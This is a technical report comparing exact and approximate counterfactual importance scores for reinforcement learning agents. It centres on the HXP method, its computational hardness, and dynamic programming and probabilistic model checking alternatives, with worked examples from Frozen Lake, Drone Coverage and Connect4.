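# Approximate and exact counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents: accuracy and cost

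## Asking which of an agent's actions mattered

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, for the immediate result. Researchers have trained agents this way for games, driving, robotics and health care. Many of these agents choose their actions with neural networks whose workings are hard to follow, which led to the field of explainable reinforcement learning. Some of its methods take a recorded run of an agent and score each action by how much it mattered to the result. To compute such a score, a program has to work out what else could have happened, and there are often many possibilities.

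Frozen Lake, a small practice problem from a public collection of test environments, illustrates the basic terms. The agent moves on a grid that represents a frozen lake, where some cells are holes and one is the goal. The state is the information available to the agent at a given moment, here just the number of its cell. The possible actions are left, down, right and up. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, and it loses if it falls into a hole. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slides to each side with probability 0.2.

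Those probabilities make up the transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The states, actions, rewards and transition function together form a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of such a problem. The agent learns a policy π, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes total reward. If the policy is deterministic, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, though on ice that action may lead to different next states.

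A history is the sequence of states and actions that occurred during an agent's attempt to cross the lake. A scenario has the same form but is hypothetical. To generate one, a program starts from some state, takes some action, and then follows the policy, with the transition function determining how the agent might slide. The number of steps it follows is the horizon, k. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of a state, such as "the agent is in a hole". *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr) combines these ideas in a method called History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP). The user supplies a history and a predicate, and HXP identifies the action or actions that mattered most for making the predicate true.

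A person reviewing a failure usually has the whole history but can still find it hard to say where things went wrong. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, mention the Uber self-driving car that failed to stop for a pedestrian as a reason why such systems must be open to scrutiny. The log of such a drive contains a very large number of small decisions, nearly all irrelevant to the accident. Successes can be just as hard to explain, since a win may depend on one good move among many that made no difference.

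One of the histories that Saulières and colleagues analyze shows why reading the log is not enough. On the second of its five moves on the lake, the agent heads left toward a hole and avoids it only because it happens to slide sideways. Someone judging the move by what happened next would overlook it. But if, for simplicity, no other hole adjoins the cell, moving left was riskier than every alternative. It had a 0.6 probability of putting the agent in the hole, compared with 0.2 for moving up or down, when the agent could slide left, and no chance on that step for moving right.

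The comparison with the other actions matters as much as the 0.6. If the agent stood on a cell with holes on all four sides, every action would end in a fall, so its choice would make no difference. The mistake would lie earlier, in whatever brought the agent there. One step of lookahead is therefore rarely enough. An action can be harmless at first and cause a fall four steps later, so the scenarios have to run to some horizon, which HXP sets by default to the length of the history.

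Another argument for comparisons is psychological. Gajcin and Dusparic cite social science evidence that people prefer explanations that contrast what happened with an alternative, though this preference does not show that such explanations work better.

 

*ACTER* (2024) presents a method that searches for alternative action sequences that would have averted an agent's failure. In its user study, participants liked these explanations more than simpler ones but became no better at diagnosing and correcting failures. The stronger reason for comparing actions is that nobody can tell a decisive move from an unlucky or irrelevant one without looking at the alternatives.

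### What "counterfactual explanation" can mean

Explanations that involve alternatives are usually called "counterfactual", but the term covers several kinds of method. In its survey of earlier work, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that alters the image on a game screen, one that changes a limited number of actions in a sequence, and one that shows what a different action would have led to. These methods answer different questions, so a good answer to one question can be useless for another.

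**What would have followed from another action?** Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, study a simulated car on a multi-lane highway. At each state, their program forces the car to take its second-best action, lets the policy drive on for a fixed number of steps (seven in their user studies), and shows the result next to what the car actually did. They describe this as answering "Why p rather than q?", where p is the fact and q is the foil, what a user might have expected. The alternative can be broader than a single action. *TalkToAgent* (2025) also covers questions about a different style of behavior, such as more cautious control, and about replacing the whole policy with another controller.

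HXP also assesses which actions mattered, but with a number instead of the picture that Amitai and colleagues produce. This importance score is the probability that the predicate holds at the horizon after the action taken, minus the average of that probability over the other available actions. HXP draws the chance events afresh for each alternative, whereas the strict counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) keep what the history reveals about those events.

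**What different state would have made the agent act differently?** This sense of "counterfactual explanation" comes from supervised learning, where a model maps an input to a label. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a person whose loan application was rejected by an AI system and who wants to know what to change to get it accepted. In reinforcement learning, the input is the state and the label is the action. If an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man moves right, the explanation might be a slightly altered screen on which it would have moved left. The altered screen gives a user some idea of what the agent responds to, but it doesn't show whether moving left would have gone better.

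A counterfactual explanation can be about an action's outcome or about the agent's choice of action, and the two are easy to confuse. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces counterfactual explanations with a walking robot that turns left because it would have fallen into a hole had it gone straight. This example is about the outcome of an action, but the methods in the paper's software library search for a similar or reachable state in which the agent would choose a different action.

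**Which features of the state caused the choice?** Saliency maps, a common tool, highlight the parts of an image that most affected the agent's decision. One way to make such a map is to blur a patch of the screen and check how much the decision changes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) presents a more formal method, which builds a causal model of the computation that produces the policy, removes the irrelevant parts, and searches the rest for sets of variables that caused the action. Explanations of this kind overlap with those based on altered states. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies both as "feature importance" because both vary the state and observe the action.

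An outcome comparison instead holds the state fixed, varies the action and measures what follows. For the agent beside the hole, it gives the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0 worked out above. A search over states might find a neighboring cell where the policy goes up. A ranking of features would show almost nothing, because the state has only one feature, the cell number. For a drone whose state includes the trees around it, a ranking might correctly identify the tree that made the drone turn, but it would not show whether turning mattered.

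From here on, this report mainly covers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and in particular how to score a whole history of actions this way. Few researchers have worked on this. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers from up to 2024, and only 13 of them explain a particular sequence of an agent's behavior. Four of those 13 identify the most important elements of the sequence. Comparisons between methods are also scarce across the field. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within it, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

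### The test environments

Saulières and colleagues tested HXP on Frozen Lake and two other problems, chosen to differ in size and in where the uncertainty comes from. Their lake is a ten-by-ten grid with the probabilities given above. Its predicates concern reaching the goal, falling into a hole, and arriving at a given cell or region. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay used a different version in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, where the chosen direction and the two sideways slides each have a probability of one third, so no single result is most likely.

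The same paper by Saulières, Cooper and Bannay introduced Drone Coverage, which has four drones on a windy ten-by-ten grid with trees. Each drone covers the three-by-three square around it, and its cover is perfect if that square contains no trees or other drones. A drone's state consists of its position and the contents of the five-by-five square around it. The drone can move left, down, right or up, or stop. Perfect cover earns a reward of 3, and imperfect cover earns 0.25 for each free cell. The drone loses 1 for each other drone in its five-by-five square. A drone that crashes into a tree or another drone gets a reward of −3 and disappears from the grid.

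After a drone moves, the wind pushes it one cell left, down, right or up, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The wind has no effect on a drone that stops or moves directly into it. A drone that moves right in open space ends up two cells to the right with probability 0.4 and one cell to the right with probability 0.1. Otherwise it ends up one cell to the right and one cell up or down. All four drones share one policy, and their combined reward averaged 11.69 out of a possible 12 over the last hundred training episodes.

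In the HXP experiments on Drone Coverage, Saulières and colleagues simplified the wind because they could not otherwise have examined every scenario. When they scored one drone's actions, they let the wind vary for that drone only and assumed that it always pushed the other three to the right. As they acknowledge, even their exhaustive scores are therefore exact only for a simpler problem than the one the drones trained on. The predicates come in local and global versions, such as "this drone has perfect cover" and "all drones have perfect cover".

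In Connect4, two players drop tokens into the seven columns of an upright board and try to line up four in a row, column or diagonal. The state is the whole board, and an action is the choice of a column. A win earns 1 and a loss −1. A draw earns 0 in the longer HXP paper and 0.5 in the shorter one, *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2023). This difference could affect what an agent learns, but the importance scores depend on predicates such as "the agent has lost", not directly on the reward.

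The chance event in Connect4 is the opponent's reply, of which there are up to seven, and fewer once columns fill up. Treating a reply as chance is a modeling decision, because the rules of Connect4 don't set the probability of each reply as the rules of the lake do for its chance events. Saulières and colleagues trained two agents against each other and, when explaining the first, took the second's move as the most probable reply. Both agents are competent, with win rates of 98% and 96% over 10,000 games against a player that moves at random. A weaker or stranger opponent would require a different transition function, which might change how much the same move matters.

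In all three environments, a program can compute an exact score by following every possible slide, gust or reply out to the horizon, although the computing time may rise steeply with each further step. The program can finish sooner by leaving out most of the scenarios, but this may change the scores and therefore which action a reviewer considers decisive.

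## The exact importance score and what it depends on

HXP scores an action by working out every way the next few steps could go, both after that action and after each of its alternatives. The calculation needs the state s in which the agent acted, the action a, the policy π, the transition function p, a predicate d and a horizon k. Saulières and colleagues begin with a list of the states that the agent might reach directly after the action, each paired with its probability:

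S(s, a) = {(s′, p(s′ | s, a)) : p(s′ | s, a) ≠ 0}

From there the agent follows its policy. For each pair (s′, q) in the list, the program looks up the policy's action π(s′) and finds every state s″ to which that action could lead. It replaces the pair with new pairs (s″, q × p(s″ | s′, π(s′))), so the probabilities multiply along each path. After k rounds the list contains the final state of every possible scenario. The utility u(s, a) is the total probability of the final states in which d is true. The program repeats the procedure for every other action available in s and takes the difference:

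imp(s, a) = u(s, a) − average of u(s, a′) over the other available actions a′

HXP scores each action in the history and shows the user the action or actions with the highest score. The paper describes scenarios of length k, but its formula applies the policy k times after the first transition, which makes k + 1 steps.

In the earlier example of the agent beside the hole, let the predicate be "the agent is in a hole". After the agent moves left, the list contains the hole with probability 0.6 and the cells above and below with probability 0.2 each. Suppose that in the cell above, the policy goes right, with a 0.2 chance of sliding up into a second hole, and that from the cell below, the agent can't fall into a hole on the next step. An agent that has fallen into a hole stays there, so after one more step the probability of being in a hole is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64.

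Since utilities are probabilities, the score lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the predicate always holds after the chosen action and never holds after any other, and −1 in the reverse case. A score of 0 means the predicate is as likely to hold after the chosen action as it is, on average, after the alternatives.

The extreme scores may be impossible in some environments. On the frozen lake, moving left and moving up can both put the agent in the same cell, so no action can make the predicate certain to hold while every other action makes it impossible. Let L, U, D and R be the probabilities that the predicate will hold at the horizon once the agent has arrived in the cell to its left, above it, below it or to its right. The utility of moving left is then 0.6L + 0.2U + 0.2D. The other three utilities follow the same pattern, so the score of moving left is (7L − U − D − 5R)/15. This score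 cannot exceed 7/15, or about 0.467, whatever the map, predicate or horizon.

The published exact score for the move toward the hole is 0.315 on a scale that runs to 1, which is about two thirds of the most that any action on this lake can score. The hole on the left (L = 1) contributes the full 0.467, but the score is 0.152 lower than that because the agent might also fall later from the other cells. The same score could mean something quite different in another environment.

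The remaining four actions in that history score −0.323, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119, so each made a fall less likely than the average alternative would have. Saulières and colleagues call an action with a negative score bad for achieving the predicate. Here the predicate is that the agent is in a hole, so such an action is good for the agent. In *Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024) instead call such an action "not important". The earlier description fits the formula better, since an action that scores −1 made the largest possible difference. Negating the predicate reverses the sign of every score, so a user who wants to know which action did most to keep the agent out of the hole can ask about "the agent is not in a hole". HXP will then pick the first move, which scores 0.323.

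### Average, best or worst alternative

The HXP score subtracts the average utility of the alternatives from that of the chosen action, but an action could also be compared with its best or worst alternative. Suppose three actions have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the agent takes the one with 0.9. Its score is 0.45 against the average alternative, 0.1 against the best and 0.8 against the worst. Adding a fourth action with a utility of 0.1 lowers the average and raises the HXP score to about 0.57, although the chosen action is unchanged.

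| Utility of the chosen action | Utilities of the alternatives | Minus the average | Minus the best | Minus the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Near-duplicate actions do occur. On an empty Connect4 board, the leftmost and rightmost columns are mirror images, and the average counts both.

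The choice of comparison can also change which action the user sees. Suppose the chosen action had a utility of 0.9 at two steps of a history. The alternatives had utilities of 0.8 and 0.1 at the first step, and both had 0.6 at the second. HXP subtracts the average utility of the alternatives, so it would score the steps 0.45 and 0.30 and report the first, even though a good substitute was available there. A comparison with the best alternative would score them 0.10 and 0.30 and report the second.

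The average is the utility the agent would have had if it had picked one of the other actions at random and then returned to its policy. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a similar comparison to find the important states on a robot's path to its goal. The robot acts randomly in a state and then follows its policy, and the state's importance is the probability that the robot returns to it. A high probability means that there are few ways around the state. Random replacement is a reasonable baseline unless a reviewer has a particular alternative in mind, which is often the case.

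Someone investigating a fall usually wants to know whether the agent could have avoided it. Answering that requires comparing the agent's action with the safest alternative, which for the predicate "in a hole" is the one with the lowest utility. Over a single step, moving left toward the hole scores 0.6 against the safest move, 0.467 against the average and 0.4 against the most dangerous alternatives. HXP already computes all of these utilities, so a program could report the comparison with the safest move without computing any more.

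A positive HXP score means only that the agent's action was better than average for the predicate, since the scores of all the actions available in a state add up to zero. The agent may not have chosen well. In the example with utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the second-best action would have scored 0.3.

Other measures describe how much is at stake in a state, regardless of what the agent did there. Many of them use the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. HXP's utility is an action value for a reward of 1 if the predicate holds at the horizon and 0 otherwise. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses an earlier measure, the highest action value in a state minus the lowest. With the three utilities above, this measure gives 0.8 whether the agent took the best action or the worst, whereas HXP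 gives 0.45 for the best and −0.75 for the worst. According to the paper, the earlier measure can pick out informative stretches of behavior, but the states it selects are not necessarily ones to aim for.

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures how much the choice of an action reduces the variance of the total reward. The variance covers every action, not only the extremes, but it also gives one number for the whole state. Such measures can direct a reviewer to the moments when a choice mattered. The reviewer needs a further comparison, such as HXP's, to tell whether the agent's own choice helped or hurt.

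### Where the score can mislead

When the importance score is an average over the alternative actions, the chosen action can score above 0 even if another action is equally good. Suppose the chosen action makes the predicate certain, m of the N alternatives would also have made it certain, and the rest would have made it impossible. The score is then 1 − m/N. If one of three alternatives is equally good, the chosen action scores 0.67. Comparing it with only the best alternative gives a score of 0, which hides that the other two would have made the predicate impossible. Both scores are correct, but a user who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

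A bigger problem arises when any one of several actions is enough to achieve the result. HXP replaces one action at a time and then lets the policy continue, so it can't detect that a group of actions mattered together. Suppose a robot has to press a button at least once in five steps, and its policy presses it at every step. If the robot skips one press, another still meets the requirement, so all five actions score 0, even though the robot would have failed without any presses.

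In a published Drone Coverage history, the predicate requires each of the four drones to be in its own quarter of the map, and two of them, Blue and Green, start in the same quarter. Blue's first action scores 0.819, and its next four score 0.025, 0, 0 and 0.005. Saulières and colleagues explain that Blue is alone in its quarter after the first action, so what it does next hardly matters. The high first score also depends on what the policy does after the other possible first actions. These lead to the required arrangement with an average probability of at most 0.181, so the policy usually fails to make up for a different first move. If it had reliably sent Blue to the empty quarter one step later, the first action would also have scored close to 0.

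This dependence on the policy can make the score misleading when the agent plays badly after the alternative. Suppose an agent takes a familiar route with a utility of 0.9. Another route would give a competent agent 0.95, but this agent rarely took it in training and would get only 0.2. If that route is the only alternative, the HXP score is 0.7. If the agent played competently afterward, the score would be −0.05. The score of 0.7 is correct for someone asking what this agent needed to do to succeed, but it would be misleading as evidence that the familiar route is better.

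Other methods share this convention. Saulières describes one in which the user proposes one or more alternative actions and the agent's policy then takes over. HXP's question includes the condition explicitly, in the words "given the agent's policy". The condition still matters when the policy is a neural network, as in Drone Coverage and Connect4, because the alternatives may lead to states that were rare in its training.

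### Why every action gets the same horizon

The default horizon is the length of the history, and it is the same for every action. In a five-step history, the program follows the consequences of each action for five steps, even those of the last action, which was chosen one step before the recorded history ends. Saulières and colleagues say that the horizon must be at least as long as the history. With a shorter horizon, the program would stop following the first action's consequences before the end of the history. For later actions, the main benefit of a horizon this long is that every score covers the same length of time. Otherwise an early action could score higher merely because its effects had longer to develop.

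Another Drone Coverage history shows what looking further ahead adds. The predicate is that the Yellow drone obtains the maximum reward. Yellow's first action scores −0.339 because it brings the drone closer to another one, Red. Its second scores 0.475, and the paper describes this move as risky but the only one at that step that starts to take Yellow away from Red. The paper presents the negative first score as support for judging actions by their long-term consequences. The result is sensible, but it is a check by eye on one history.

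The drawback of a common horizon is that the scores of later actions no longer refer to the moment when the history ended. When an agent on the lake is next to the goal and moves toward it, the action scores 0.467 over one step, the same as the move into the hole. With five steps, an agent that misses the goal has time to try again. If it would still get there with probability 0.8 from the cells on either side and 0.7 from the cell behind it, the score falls to about 0.13. The lower score is reasonable if the user cares only whether the agent arrives eventually. If the history ended at a deadline, the number of steps remaining would be the better horizon.

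Even the full horizon can be too short. An early turn may commit the agent to a part of the lake where it will fall seven steps later. At a horizon of five, no action has led to a fall yet, so every action has a utility of 0 and the turn scores 0, just as it would if it made no difference. The user can lengthen the horizon, but that takes much more computation.

The predicate also has to hold at the horizon. This makes no difference for holes, since the agent can't leave them, but a drone may enter a region and leave before the final step, in which case the scenario counts as a failure. Three of the Connect4 predicates compare the final board with the one from which the scenario started. One of them holds if the agent has gained lines of three tokens since then. Each move has its own starting board, so the criterion for success differs from one action to the next.

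### Exact for which model?

An exact score has no sampling error and covers every scenario that the transition function allows, but it is only as accurate as that function. On the version of Frozen Lake used for HXP, moving left into the hole has a one-step score of 0.467. On the more slippery version, where all three directions are equally likely, the same move on the same map scores 0.333 − 0.222 = 0.111, because moving left is less risky and moving up or down is riskier. A program that used the wrong version would get this score wrong by a factor of about four, even if it computed every scenario correctly.

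In Drone Coverage, the exact scores depend on the simplified wind, which always pushes the other three drones to the right. This is the most probable direction for each drone, with a probability of 0.4. But if the gusts on each drone are independent, all three are pushed right in only 6.4% of steps (0.4³), and the chance of this happening five steps in a row is about one in a million.

This could matter a great deal for a predicate such as "each drone is in its own region", which depends directly on where the other drones end up. The assumption applies to both the chosen action and its alternatives, so some of the error may cancel when the program subtracts one utility from another. The authors compared their approximations only with exact scores for the simplified wind, so it is unknown how much of the error cancels.

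Connect4 required a bigger assumption, because computing the exact score requires a probability for every reply the opponent might make. Neither the longer HXP paper nor the shorter one gives these probabilities; they specify only that the most probable reply is the one chosen by the second trained agent, Player 2. The slides *Predicate-based explanation of an RL agent via action importance* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023) and later slides by Saulières and colleagues label the transition function simply "Player 2's policy". That policy can't be the full model behind the exact scores if it always gives the same reply to a given position, because each action would then lead to a single scenario, leaving nothing to approximate.

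The missing probabilities could change the scores considerably. Suppose a move leaves the opponent exactly one winning reply out of seven. The agent loses at once with probability 0.14 if all replies are equally likely, and with probability 1 if Player 2 always plays the winning reply. In the paper's example of a lost game, the opponent followed Player 2's policy but had a 30% chance of playing randomly. If that policy always chose the winning reply, the probability would be about 0.74.

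In that lost game, the last two moves have the highest exact scores for the predicate "lose", 0.234 and 0.256. According to the paper, both gave Player 2 a chance to win. The scores look low for such serious mistakes. The alternatives may have been nearly as bad, or the model may have heavily weighted replies that a competent opponent would never make. A reader can't tell which without the probabilities.

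Many real problems have no available transition function. This is an acknowledged limitation of HXP, which needs the function to compute an explanation even if the agent learned without it. The function is often available for games and simulators, but not for a road full of other drivers. A team could estimate the probabilities from data, but the scores would then be exact for the estimate, including its errors. Of the four works that Saulières lists as identifying the important elements of a sequence, the two on HXP use the environment's own functions, while the other two train a model first.

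HXP also assumes a deterministic policy. The formula could be extended to a policy that sometimes randomizes, but the program would then have to follow every action the policy might take and multiply by its probability. This would add to the branching that the environment already causes.

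## Why exact scores are expensive, and when they are not

If every action has b possible outcomes, there are up to b^k scenarios after k steps. On the frozen lake, each action can move the agent in any of three directions, so five steps allow 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. HXP has to follow that many for each of the four actions available at each of the five steps of a history, or 4,860 in total.

| Environment | Outcomes per step | Scenarios per action, 5 steps | Scenarios for a 5-step history | Scenarios per action, 10 steps |
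|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 3 | 243 | 4,860 | 59,049 |
| Drone Coverage, wind varying for one drone | up to 4 | 1,024 | 25,600 | 1,048,576 |
| Connect4 | up to 7 | 16,807 | 588,245 | 282,475,249 |

These figures are upper limits, because the wind can't move a drone that stops, columns in Connect4 fill up, and some scenarios end early. But the additional transition in HXP's published formula would multiply every figure by another factor of b. The length of the history matters most. Since the horizon is as long as the history by default, doubling the history doubles the number of actions to score and squares the maximum number of scenarios per action. For a Connect4 history with 12 moves by the agent, that maximum is 7¹², or nearly 14 billion.

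The number of scenarios rises even faster when several things vary at once. If the wind varied for all four drones, each step would have up to 4⁴ = 256 joint outcomes, and five steps would allow about 1.1 trillion scenarios. Fixing the wind for three of the drones reduces this to 1,024.

### The comparison with finding cliques

Saulières and colleagues compare HXP's calculation with a well-studied graph problem to show that a fast general method is unlikely. A slow method alone wouldn't show this, because someone may find a faster one. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. A clique is a group of vertices with an edge between every pair.

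The obvious way to look for a clique of k vertices among n is to check every group of k, and the number of groups grows roughly as n^k. With k = 10, doubling the number of vertices in a large graph makes the search take about a thousand times longer. A much better algorithm would run in time f(k) × N^h, where N is the size of the input and h is a constant that does not depend on k. Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. A larger k may still make the computation much slower, but it doesn't change how the time grows with the size of the input.

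Nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding k-cliques, and most specialists believe that none exists. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also provide one for finding k-cliques. #W[1]-hard is the equivalent for counting them. Saulières and colleagues prove that, with the horizon as the parameter k, deciding whether any scenario ends with the predicate true is W[1]-hard, and computing the probability that a scenario ends that way is #W[1]-hard.

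The proof turns a graph into a decision process. The agent stands on a vertex, and its policy is to color that vertex red. The environment then moves it to a non-red vertex chosen uniformly at random. The state is the agent's position and the set of red vertices. After k steps there are k red vertices, and the predicate is true if they form a clique.

For k = 3, the graph with vertices A to E and edges AB, AC, BC, BD, CD and DE has two cliques of k vertices, ABC and BCD. An agent that starts on A colors it, moves to one of the four other vertices, colors that one, and moves to one of the remaining three, so there are 12 equally likely orders. Only "B then C" and "C then B" complete a clique, so the probability of completing one is 2/12, or 1/6. Multiplying this by the six ways to choose two other vertices to go with A gives 1, the number of three-vertex cliques that contain A.

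For agents that start on B, C, D and E, the probabilities are 2/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Multiplied by 6, all five probabilities add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. This total includes each clique three times, once for each of its vertices, so the graph has two cliques. A program that could compute such probabilities quickly for every environment could therefore count cliques quickly in every graph.

Computing an importance score, which is a difference between utilities, is as hard as computing the utilities themselves. Saulières and colleagues treat this as evident, although a difference can in principle be easier to compute than its terms. To show it, add one action to the problem as the agent's only alternative at the first step, and let it lead to a dead end where the predicate is never true. This alternative has a utility of 0, so the score equals the utility of the chosen action.

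### Which environments are hard

The theorem is about environments in general, including ones built to be difficult. In the proof, the number of outcomes per step grows with the graph, because the agent can jump to any vertex that isn't red. On the frozen lake, each step has three outcomes however large the lake is. Listing every scenario there takes time proportional to 3^k times a modest function of the input size, which already has the form f(k) × N^h. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the lake, although 3^k scenarios are still too many to list for a long history.

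A short horizon also reduces the time needed to compute an exact score. In *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, Saulières and colleagues show that for any constant horizon, computing a score takes polynomial time in the input size, provided that the number of outcomes per step is also polynomial in the input size. The exponent rises with the horizon, which is why their backward method uses short horizons.

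The states in the proof also have to record which vertices the agent has visited. A graph with 50 vertices has 2⁵⁰ possible records, more than a quadrillion. This record can make the problem hard even if each step has only two outcomes. Suppose the environment tosses a coin at each of k steps and adds the result to the state. The predicate can then be any yes-or-no formula about the k tosses, and its probability is the share of the 2^k possible sequences that satisfy the formula. Counting those sequences is a standard #P-hard problem, meaning it is at least as hard as counting any set of objects that a computer can check quickly one by one. Saulières and colleagues classify importance scores as #P-hard too.

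The state on the frozen lake is only a cell number, with no record of how the agent got there. Exact scores can therefore be found with much less computation.

### Merging scenarios that reach the same state

Suppose the policy goes right in every cell of an open stretch of ice. Two steps give nine possible scenarios but only six final cells. The agent can reach the cell diagonally up and to the right by moving right and then sliding up, or in the reverse order. Each order has a probability of 0.12. From then on, both scenarios have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, because the policy and the transition function depend only on the current state. A program can therefore merge the two into one entry with a probability of 0.24. After five steps, the 243 scenarios end in only 21 cells.

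Merging does not change the result, because it only adds up probabilities that the program would have added later. HXP's published definition does not include this step. It collects pairs of states and probabilities in a set, which taken literally would keep only one of two identical pairs and lose the other's probability of 0.12. A program has to either keep both pairs or add their probabilities together, and adding them takes less computation.

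The calculation can also run backward from the horizon, a technique called dynamic programming. Let V₀(s) be 1 if the predicate is true in state s and 0 otherwise, and let Vⱼ(s) be the probability that it will be true after j more steps of the policy. Then:

Vⱼ₊₁(s) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, π(s)) × Vⱼ(s′)

u(s, a) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ(s′)

On a lake with 100 cells, each round takes at most 100 × 3 multiplications, so five rounds take at most 1,500. HXP uses the same horizon for every action, so one table of Vₖ is enough for the whole history. Each utility then takes three more multiplications, or 60 in total for four actions at each of five steps. The saving is small for such a short history. At a horizon of 50, however, the table takes at most 15,000 multiplications, while there can be up to 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, scenarios for each action.

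Connect4 benefits less because tokens stay where the players drop them, so the board partly records the game, much like the red vertices in the proof. Two scenarios merge only if different orders of play put the same colors in the same cells. For the three predicates that compare the final board with the starting one, the program would also need a new table for each move in the history.

Drone Coverage is somewhere in between. Four drones on 100 cells have about 100 million possible arrangements, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the 1.1 trillion scenarios that arise when the wind varies for every drone. From any one starting position, the drones may reach only a fraction of those arrangements. Merging might therefore have made exact scores possible for the wind that the drones trained on, at least for short histories.

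A table can't list every state when states are continuous, such as a car's exact speed and position. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) extends the recursion to continuous states by replacing the sum with an integral, which a program usually has to approximate.

### Model checking of learned policies

Researchers in probabilistic model checking have used calculations like these for decades. They often work with Markov chains, which have chance events but no choices. Fixing an agent's policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, because the policy settles every choice. Hansson and Jonsson introduced a way to write properties such as "after a request, there is at least a 98% probability of service within 2 seconds" as formulas in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (1994). Their algorithms use a number of arithmetic operations that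 is polynomial in the size of the chain and of the formula. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that this kind of analysis is exhaustive and gives numerically exact answers, whereas simulation gives approximate ones.

The closest standard problem to HXP's utility is step-bounded reachability, the probability of reaching a goal state within a given number of steps. Li, Guo and colleagues define it in two ways in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026), by working backward from the goal and by pushing a merged distribution of states forward, and they prove that the results agree. Step-bounded reachability counts a scenario as a success as soon as it reaches the goal, so it can be higher than HXP's utility if the agent may leave the goal before the horizon.

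Li and colleagues also show that computation remains slow when there are too many states. In their main example, several professors have to answer a scheduling poll, and each is away, answering or done, so N professors give 3^N states. With 12 professors, or 531,441 states, the running time of every tool they tested appeared to grow in proportion to the horizon, but it still grew exponentially as professors were added. Their own tool uses graphics processors and is much faster, but its running time also grows exponentially with the number of professors. Dynamic programming works well for long horizons as long as the state doesn't include too many variables.

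*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) applied model checking to trained neural network policies. The tool of the same name uses Storm, an established model checker that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. It starts from the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this until it finds no new states, so it expands each state once, however many scenarios pass through it. For a policy on a small frozen lake, it built a model with 14 states and 34 transitions in a quarter of a second. Storm then calculated that the probability of falling into the water was 0.18, and the time this took rounded to zero.

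The same study tested an agent for the Atari game James Bond against a property with a 15-step limit. The policy could reach 159,744 states, each with about seven possible next states, so there could have been trillions of separate scenarios to list. Storm checked the property in 0.28 seconds, but building the model took 33 minutes. The method failed on a collision-avoidance problem with almost 3 million states and 89 million transitions.

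*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a learned policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The policy's Markov chain has 717 states and 35,045 transitions, or about 49 possible next states for each state. Listing every five-step scenario for a single action could therefore mean listing around 280 million. Dynamic programming would take about 175,000 multiplications over the same five steps and would cover every starting state. Another 112,821 multiplications, one for each transition in the full model, would give the utilities of all the available treatments in every state.

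Gross found that the policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest possible in the model. The model's transition probabilities are estimated from about 17,000 patient records, so the result may not hold for real patients. COOL-MC also requires the policy to depend only on the current state. If a treatment depended on the patient's earlier condition, the state would have to include that information, which would increase the number of states.

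Exact checks can reveal failures that don't show up in an average. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small neural networks that controlled a simulated taxi. One requirement was that the taxi finish two jobs without carrying a passenger while low on fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but an exact check with Storm showed that it had no chance of meeting the requirement. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose the actions themselves.

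These studies computed probabilities for whole policies, not importance scores for single actions. HXP would add little work when the model already fits in memory, since the program only has to change the first action and reuse the table for later steps.

### Small errors and rare outcomes

When there are too many states to list, a program can estimate a utility by running the policy in many random scenarios and counting how often the predicate holds. About 740 scenarios are enough to come within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, no matter how many are possible. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which concerns exact probabilities.

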